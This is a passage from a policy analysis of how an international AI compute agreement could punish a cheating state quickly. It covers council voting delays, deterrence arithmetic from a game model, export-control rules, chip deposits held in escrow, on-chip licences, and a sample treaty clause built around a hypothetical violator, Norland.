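| 6 | 10.25 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | None |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.7 | 0.8 | None | None |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.2 | None | None | None |
| 24 | 5.74 | None | None | None | None |

"None" means that even an immediate response would not deter cheating. At month 18, a council that is certain to act has about six days to do so.

The same condition also determines how likely a vote must be to succeed. At the start of the pause, a vote needs at least a 65% chance of success if it causes no delay, 75% if it causes a two-month delay, and 99% if it causes a five-month delay. If the chance is below 32%, no amount of monitoring deters cheating, because even immediate detection leads to a response too rarely.

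The voting rule can determine whether a council falls above or below these figures. In the earlier example, five members are each 80% likely to favour a response. If three votes are enough, the vote succeeds 94% of the time, and at the start of the pause the council can take about four and a half months to decide. If all five must agree, the vote succeeds 33% of the time, which is barely above the minimum. Deterrence would then require more than five times as much monitoring as the parties would pay for, even if the council acted at once. In a council of two where the accused has a veto, *q* is practically zero, so only responses outside the council can deter.

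Delay can be worthwhile if it wins votes. A council that has already taken two months might use a third month to persuade a doubtful member. The extra month would raise the required chance of success at the start of the pause from 75% to 81%, so it helps only if it makes the vote considerably more likely to succeed. Waiting a month for a report that changes nobody's mind weakens deterrence.

Requiring a second test would cause a similar delay. If the council required two findings, each arriving at random at the highest feasible rate, the chance of both arriving within the first 12-month window would be 14%. In practice the second should come sooner, because inspectors would know from the first where to look. But they would need access to the site within weeks, and the accused has a strong incentive to delay it.

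A 42-day delay, like the one before the League of Nations' trade sanctions on Italy, would be short enough until about month 13 of the pause. A 30-day procedure like snapback would be short enough until almost month 15, provided the response itself began at once. The 15 months that the Security Council took in the case of Iran would be too long even at the start of the pause.

Treating *q* as a fixed number is a considerable simplification. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) makes the same simplification, since only the attacker makes a strategic choice and the coalition's response follows from its voting rule. But an accused government can threaten voters, buy them off or ask them for patience, and a longer delay gives it more time to do so. The chance of a successful vote may therefore fall while the council deliberates, in which case the tolerable delays are shorter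 than the table shows.

The assumption that the injured country accepts a failed vote is also doubtful. It would get 0.6 by waiting and 1.0 by restarting, so it has good reason to ignore the council. If the cheater expects this, the outcome is again close to Gan's original result. In that case, the vote matters mainly for measures that need other states, such as a ban on chip sales.

### If the penalty hurts less than a restart

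In the model, the response costs the cheater 2.2 because it loses its monopoly and has to race. A council would probably vote for something milder. If a sanction costs the cheater *L*, the condition becomes

q × L × (1 − e^(−m(w − v))) ≥ 0.7

With the highest affordable level of monitoring, the chance of a finding within the first 12 months is 49%. Even if the vote is immediate and certain to succeed, the cheater must then lose at least 1.44 from the sanction to be deterred, about two thirds of what it would lose from a restart. If the vote is only 80% likely to succeed, the loss must be at least 1.8. A sanction that imposes a loss of less than 0.7 would not deter cheating even if it immediately followed every breach, because the cheater would still gain more than it lost.

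*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* reaches a similar result in its own model, where deterrence works in a wider range of cases the more the attacker loses from the coalition's response. A council that cannot make its votes more reliable can partly compensate with a heavier penalty, but members who would also lose from that penalty may then be less willing to vote for it.

A restart has to begin before the follower catches up, but a trade ban can still hurt afterwards, so the deadline for sanctions meant purely as punishment may be later than the model implies. The extra time is uncertain, because a country with the world's most capable AI might be hard to punish by any means. If the aim is to stop a training run, however, the council may have much less time than the window suggests, since Norland needed only about eleven weeks to pass its limit.

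A sanction that made the cheater stop would also be better for everybody than a restart. In the model, a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe and leaves each country with 1.0. The delay of a vote might be worth accepting if a council could impose a sanction strong enough to end the breach without a race.

### Closer rivals and slower growth in compute

The 12-month window depends on a follower that learns most of what it knows from the leader. A follower with more chips of its own catches up sooner. Gan gives the windows and last workable dates for several such cases, and subtracting 6.89 months from each window gives the time for a vote that is certain to succeed:

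| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Longest decision delay at the start (months) | Last workable date with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of early progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 5.1 | Month 18.9 |
| Same lag, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 2.2 | Month 8.0 |
| Same lag, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 0.7 | Month 2.5 |
| Same lag, no diffusion, as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | None | Never |
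| Equal rivals, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 5.1 | Month 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | None | Never |

The window needs a different definition when the rivals are equal, because whichever one cheats is immediately ahead. Gan defines it as the time a cheater needs to build a lead that its rival cannot recover from, with the lead measured in months of full-speed progress at the start of the period. Nobody knows how large that lead must be, and the last two rows show how much the result depends on it.

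The leader can cheat too, and in the main example Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that response time also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the longest tolerable delay at month 12 falls from 1.7 months to about four days.

Slower growth in compute gives the council more time. If the follower's research capacity grew half as fast, its catch-up time at the start would be 13.3 months, which would leave 6.4 months for a certain vote instead of 5.1. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. In the model, the follower's window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking.

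Such a freeze would also limit what the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder", which is compute that an agreement keeps out of AI development but that countries could use for very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. But countries might find a freeze harder to accept than a pause on development, because they would lose much of the commercial use of AI that a pause would still allow.

Cheaper monitoring also gives a council more time. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and a council that is certain to act could take 3.4 months longer at each date up to month 18. At month 24, it would have 2.3 months instead of none. At the start, it would have almost a month even if the follower had as much compute as the leader. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would work from the first day.

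Gan also considers an agreement that commits both countries to the same safety research. The shared research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. A council would gain about a month and a half, and with no delay, the last workable date would move to month 25.5.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. Modest changes to these values can eliminate most of the time available for a vote. If the leader expected to win 60% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and find cheating more tempting. The critical window would rise to 11.15 months, and a council certain to act would have less than four weeks to decide at the start.

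The assumed risk of catastrophe matters even more. A race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe in the game, but an 80% chance in the scenario used in the rest of the paper. At 80%, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, even the injured country would have no reason to vote for a restart.

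A lower risk doesn't solve the problem. If a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart the race is credible from the outset, but the countries gain less by avoiding it and will pay less for monitoring. Cooperation then works only until month 0.1, which leaves practically no time for a vote. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation works until month 5.3.

The model also assumes that findings are always true. A council that must guard against false findings needs time to check them, and Gan accepts that such errors could make cooperation harder. Renewing the agreement repeatedly could make cooperation easier, because each country would also have future cooperation to lose. The model covers only one review period at a time, so the figures include neither effect.

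The deadlines are probably too strict because Gan treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. In the calibration, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the 36-month pause ends, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. This is because the follower's own research is so much slower. If only that milestone matters, the breakout fails even without a response, and a council would have far more than five months to act. If a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm, for example through a military or cyber operation, the shorter deadlines apply.

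## Writing a clause that depends less on a later vote

Instead of relying on a council vote after a breach, the parties can fix the penalty in advance, let each government decide for itself, or leave the decision to whoever holds the violator's assets or the keys to its chips. All of these can be faster than a vote, but they make wrongful or self-interested penalties more likely.

### Penalties fixed before the breach

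The simplest alternative is a list of observable breaches with an automatic penalty for each. A state that refuses an inspection, for example, might receive no new chips from the other parties until it lets the inspectors in. The IAEA already penalizes members automatically when they fall two years behind on their contributions. Governments choose the penalty before they know who will break the rule, so nobody is yet defending an ally, and the violator has no vote to delay.

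The main objection is that automatic penalties also hit innocent states, and small error rates add up. Suppose an agreement covers 100 sites and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given year. The chance of at least one wrongful penalty is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in a year and more than 99% over five years.

A second, independent check that wrongly confirms only 5% of false alarms would cut the yearly chance of a wrongful penalty from 63% to about 5%. This calculation assumes that false alarms at different sites are unrelated. If all the sites used the same faulty monitoring software, a single error could lead to penalties against many states at once. A drafter can also keep the first penalty small and reversible, since a state can recover from a week without chip deliveries.

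A rich government might also accept a fixed penalty and continue to refuse. The agreement can raise the penalty each week the refusal continues, though each increase also makes a mistaken penalty more harmful.

### Suspending one's own obligations

International law already gives an injured state some freedom to respond. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Article 65 normally requires a state taking either step to give notice and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. A three-month wait would be tolerable six months into Gan's pause but too long twelve months in, so a compute agreement should set its own shorter period.

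This right is credible because the injured state needs nobody's help to use it. But a government that wants to leave the agreement can also use it, by citing a doubtful breach. A drafter could let a party suspend only the obligation that the other side broke, and only for 60 days unless a neutral panel confirms the breach. Even so, a frightened government might not return to its limits when the 60 days end.

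### A penalty that one state decides

On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule that lets the United States penalise other countries without anyone else's approval. The rule took effect four days later. Suppliers now need an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

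Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives. Norland's 4,000 chips would be more than five times the threshold. TPP measures capacity, so an official can apply the threshold without knowing what the chips computed.

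One part of the rule closely resembles a penalty for refusing an inspection. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that if a data centre will not give a supplier information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it first resolves the doubt. The data centre can therefore lose its chips without anyone proving whom it serves.

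The rule also threatens whole countries. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department promises to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and to "consider a range of consequences" for them. These include:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for the advanced chips it buys;
- a lower status in the American export control system;
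- trade blacklisting and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved.

The Commerce Secretary can also add to the list of countries whose advanced chip imports need a licence in most cases, and has to consult only one other senior official to do so. The list now covers Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

These threats are triggered sanctions too. The word "consider" does not commit Washington to any measure, and a government that tolerates evasion cannot know which one to expect. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold face similar uncertainty. They have 90 days to obtain a licence, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to those that apply but do not receive one in time.

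Even a single government may have to overcome internal disagreement. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the rule's authorship as a sign that American agencies were split over whether to issue it.

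The rule is stronger on speed than on legitimacy. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, although that rule did not expressly mention it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements "contestable". US-based companies are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if their suppliers file monthly reports, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that some chip designers in Israel, a US ally, face immediate disruption.

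Other parties to a treaty would probably not accept a judge that changes its reading of the rules and exempts its own companies. The United States can manage without their consent here because it controls technology the chips depend on. It could not in 2020, when other governments ignored its claim to have restored UN sanctions on Iran.

For a compute agreement, speed matters most in the first weeks, when a training run may still be under way. Legitimacy matters more as months pass and governments have to explain to their companies why they are still losing sales. A clause can provide both by letting penalties start quickly and making them easier to lift later.

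### Deposits that a violator would lose

In an escrow, a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps a promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider escrow as a way for the United States to convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They want to make a rival less likely to attack first out of fear. Escrow could also secure a promise to limit compute.

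Escrow is attractive because the violator has already handed over its assets when the breach occurs, and nobody has to give up trade to punish it. But an owner that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then to cheat. Patell and Guest suggest depositing chips in a country over which the owner has little control, while letting the owner use them remotely. The chips can then stay there indefinitely, and the host can seize or destroy them after a violation.

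The right size for the deposit is hard to judge. A deposit large enough to deter anyone is politically difficult, and a sum that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. If a party's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a fixed deposit worth 20% of its chips at the start is worth only 5% after a year and 1.25% after two. An agreement should therefore set the deposit as a share of each party's chips and require each party to top it up twice a year.

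A powerful state might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the attacker would have to strike there at the same time as it struck its rival. Few countries would want to host a deposit on those terms. The November rule would also be an obstacle to a Chinese deposit of American-designed chips, because Chinese companies would be using them remotely from a third country.

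Patell and Guest also discuss automatic degradation, in which a signal that a state has broken its promise locks or damages some of that state's own assets. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts power to important military data centres after an American first strike. In a compute agreement, the signal could be evidence of a forbidden training run, and the assets could be the violator's declared clusters. The parties would have to agree on how long the lock lasts and whether the penalty weakens over time.

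No ally can block such a penalty, but a rival can try to trigger it with false evidence. Forging an authenticated message may be difficult, but fooling a sensor that measures heat or radio emissions may be easier. An error could be disastrous if nobody can cancel the penalty, but a powerful violator may force anyone with that power to use it. Patell and Guest leave open whether anyone should be able to cancel the penalty, and they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept either escrow or degradation today.

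A state can also build new systems without the mechanism. This is a serious gap for a compute agreement, because a state is most likely to break the limit on hidden chips. Shutting down Norland's declared chips can still punish it for using undeclared ones, but it will not stop the secret run.

### Licences and shared keys

Chips could instead carry a licence that lapses unless somebody renews it. If renewal needs the other parties' approval, the chips turn off during a deadlock and the violator no longer benefits from delay. This has roughly the same effect as a reverse vote, except that nobody has to enforce the result at a border.

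Ansari describes one design in which each chip contains about 10,000 small security blocks that check the licence and subtract from an allowance as the chip computes. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. If each chip's licence allowed 10²¹ operations, Norland's 4,000 chips could perform 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40% of the limit, before needing a renewal after about 29 days. The licence should also have an expiry date, because otherwise Norland could save unused operations for one large run.

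The objection is that whoever renews the licences could shut down chips that hospitals and banks rely on, by mistake or to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. Longer licences would give the owner more time to appeal, but would also let a cheater keep computing for longer before the licence expired.

Shared keys reduce the reliance on a later vote further, because each party holds a key that the other's computing needs and can halt that computing by withholding it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions this as the more favourable of two ways to enforce an agreement, but assumes for the rest of the paper that the parties do not have it. If one party withheld its key, the other would probably do the same and both would stop, which is much safer than the race that follows when an injured state restarts its own programme.

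However, each side would be tempted to halt the other's computing in any serious crisis, and anyone who stole the keys could do the same. Requiring several keyholders to agree before a halt would protect against one hostile government, but it would also bring back the collective decision that the keys were meant to avoid.

None of this hardware is ready for use between rival states. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include licences that work offline. The MIRI draft, however, mentions kill switches only as an option it does not include. Ansari cites an earlier review that found no working prototypes of on-chip controls. The design with many small blocks leaves each block physically exposed on the chip. A single guarded processor would be easier to protect, but it could fail all at once, and no published work has established how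 much it would slow the chip. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the guarded processor might need "several years" of development.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that the operator of a monitored facility can already cut power to all its chips from one point, and that inspectors can check that the chips stay off. They regard complete shutdown as a last resort for cases that monitoring cannot resolve. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on this power switch and on the operator's willingness to use it.

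### Leaving before the penalty arrives

A slow penalty also gives the accused party time to leave the agreement. Finke recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when that country started building could be free of the limits by the time the data centre was finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

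Finke did not choose this period with an accused party in mind. If Norland gave notice of withdrawal on the day inspectors accused it, a council that needed five months to decide would be voting on a former member. The League of Nations and the snapback procedure were fast enough to avoid this, but the Security Council's first sanctions on Iran and the OPCW's suspension of Syria were not.

Leaving out the right to withdraw would not necessarily help. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. But Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out, because their view of AI may change quickly. Finke also warns that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

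A better solution is to let the state leave but keep the case open. The agreement can provide that penalties for earlier breaches continue after withdrawal, and that the host keeps the deposit until inspectors make a final visit. It could also pause the notice period while a case is pending. A rival could abuse that by filing repeated complaints, so the pauses would need a limit, such as 60 days in total.

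### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines these elements for the ten-state agreement that Norland signed. It assumes that each party has deposited some of its chips in another country and uses them remotely. The paragraphs are a starting point for negotiation, and a drafter could change the numbers.

1. **Refused inspection.** If a party keeps inspectors out of a site for 48 hours, the other parties shall stop chip deliveries to it on day 3, and the host shall suspend its access to its deposited chips. Both shall resume within 24 hours of the inspectors' entry.
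2. **Suspected training run.** When inspectors report evidence of a forbidden run (day 0), the accused shall either admit them or switch off the site by day 3. If it does neither, the losses in paragraph 1 begin at once.
3. **Finding.** The accused shall reply by day 14. By day 21 a standing panel of five experts shall decide whether a breach occurred. A finding needs four votes. If the panel makes none, the case lapses until inspectors bring new evidence.
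4. **Sanctions.** On day 31 the parties shall stop selling the violator chips and chip-making equipment, and the host shall confiscate its deposit. Each party may also suspend the limit that the violator broke. None of this happens if at least six of the nine other parties vote to stop it. The accused has no vote.
5. **Review.** The panel shall review the case every 90 days, starting on day 121. Sanctions end if it finds that the breach has stopped, or if five of the nine vote to lift them. The host shall not destroy the deposit before the first review, and shall return it if the panel reverses its finding.
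6. **Withdrawal.** A party may leave on 120 days' notice. Cases that began before it left continue, and so do any resulting penalties.

The 48 hours in the first paragraph allow for a fire, a storm or a guard who misunderstood his orders. Under the second paragraph, a government with military secrets can have inspectors watch from outside for signs that a site is drawing power, instead of letting them in. The expert panel needs substitutes who take over automatically when a seat falls vacant, because opponents of a penalty have often blocked appointments rather than the penalty itself.

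In Norland's case, five governments want to punish it, two friendly governments oppose sanctions and two abstain. Stopping the sanctions takes six votes, and the opponents would have only four even if both abstainers joined them. The sanctions would go ahead about 97% of the time if each of the nine governments independently had a 30% chance of voting to stop them. If the agreement instead required six votes to start sanctions, and each government independently had a 70% chance of voting yes, they would go ahead only 73% of the time.

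Under the clause, sanctions begin 31 days after the inspectors' report, including the time for a finding. Withdrawal requires four months' notice, so Norland cannot leave before then. In the extended version of Gan's model, 31 days is short enough until almost month 15 of a pause if the response is certain, or until about month 11 if the injured country then needs another month to restart. By month 18, only the duty to open or switch off the site would take effect in time.

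The sanctions must also be severe enough. If there is a 97% chance that they go ahead, the violator would have to lose about 1.6 in Gan's units from them at the start of the pause and 2.1 at month 12, nearly as much as the 2.2 it would lose from a restart. A ban on future chip sales alone might well cause a smaller loss than that.

The timing is tighter for a single training run. Suppose the technician's photographs reach inspectors five weeks into Norland's eleven-week run. Norland should open the warehouse or switch it off within days. If it refuses, the full sanctions begin in the tenth week, and they do not physically stop the chips. If the photographs arrive in the eighth week, the run finishes before the sanctions start.

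### What each party would object to

*The United States* would object that five experts could start sanctions against it and that it would need six other governments to stop them. The present administration has rejected much weaker forms of international control. Washington would also have to give up some of its discretion under the November rule, at least towards other parties. In return, China would lose its ability to block a penalty. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether Washington thinks China or the United States is more likely to cheat.

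China would object that the penalties are lopsided. Stopping chip deliveries would hurt China little unless Washington first agreed to sell it more advanced chips, and those sales would strengthen the country Washington most wants to restrain. China would probably also suspect that American intelligence agencies were choosing the inspection sites, and it would not accept Taiwan as an equal party, even though the clause depends on chips made there.

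Chip-making countries would object to paying most of the cost. A common fund could compensate their companies for lost sales, but the parties would have to pay into it before a breach, since they may not keep promises to share the cost afterwards.

Countries that host data centres, such as Malaysia and Singapore, would object to losing chips over a tenant's conduct. Switching off a whole building would also interrupt service to every other customer in it. The agreement could let the host switch off only the suspected racks if inspectors can verify that they stay off. It could also entitle the host to compensation if the panel finds no breach.

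The clause would need to change in an agreement between only the United States and China, because the accuser would be the only voter. The outcome would depend on the panel, and the two governments would have to agree in advance on its neutral fifth member. If they couldn't agree on one, they could still keep the first two paragraphs, the deposits, and a limited right to suspend obligations, none of which needs a vote.
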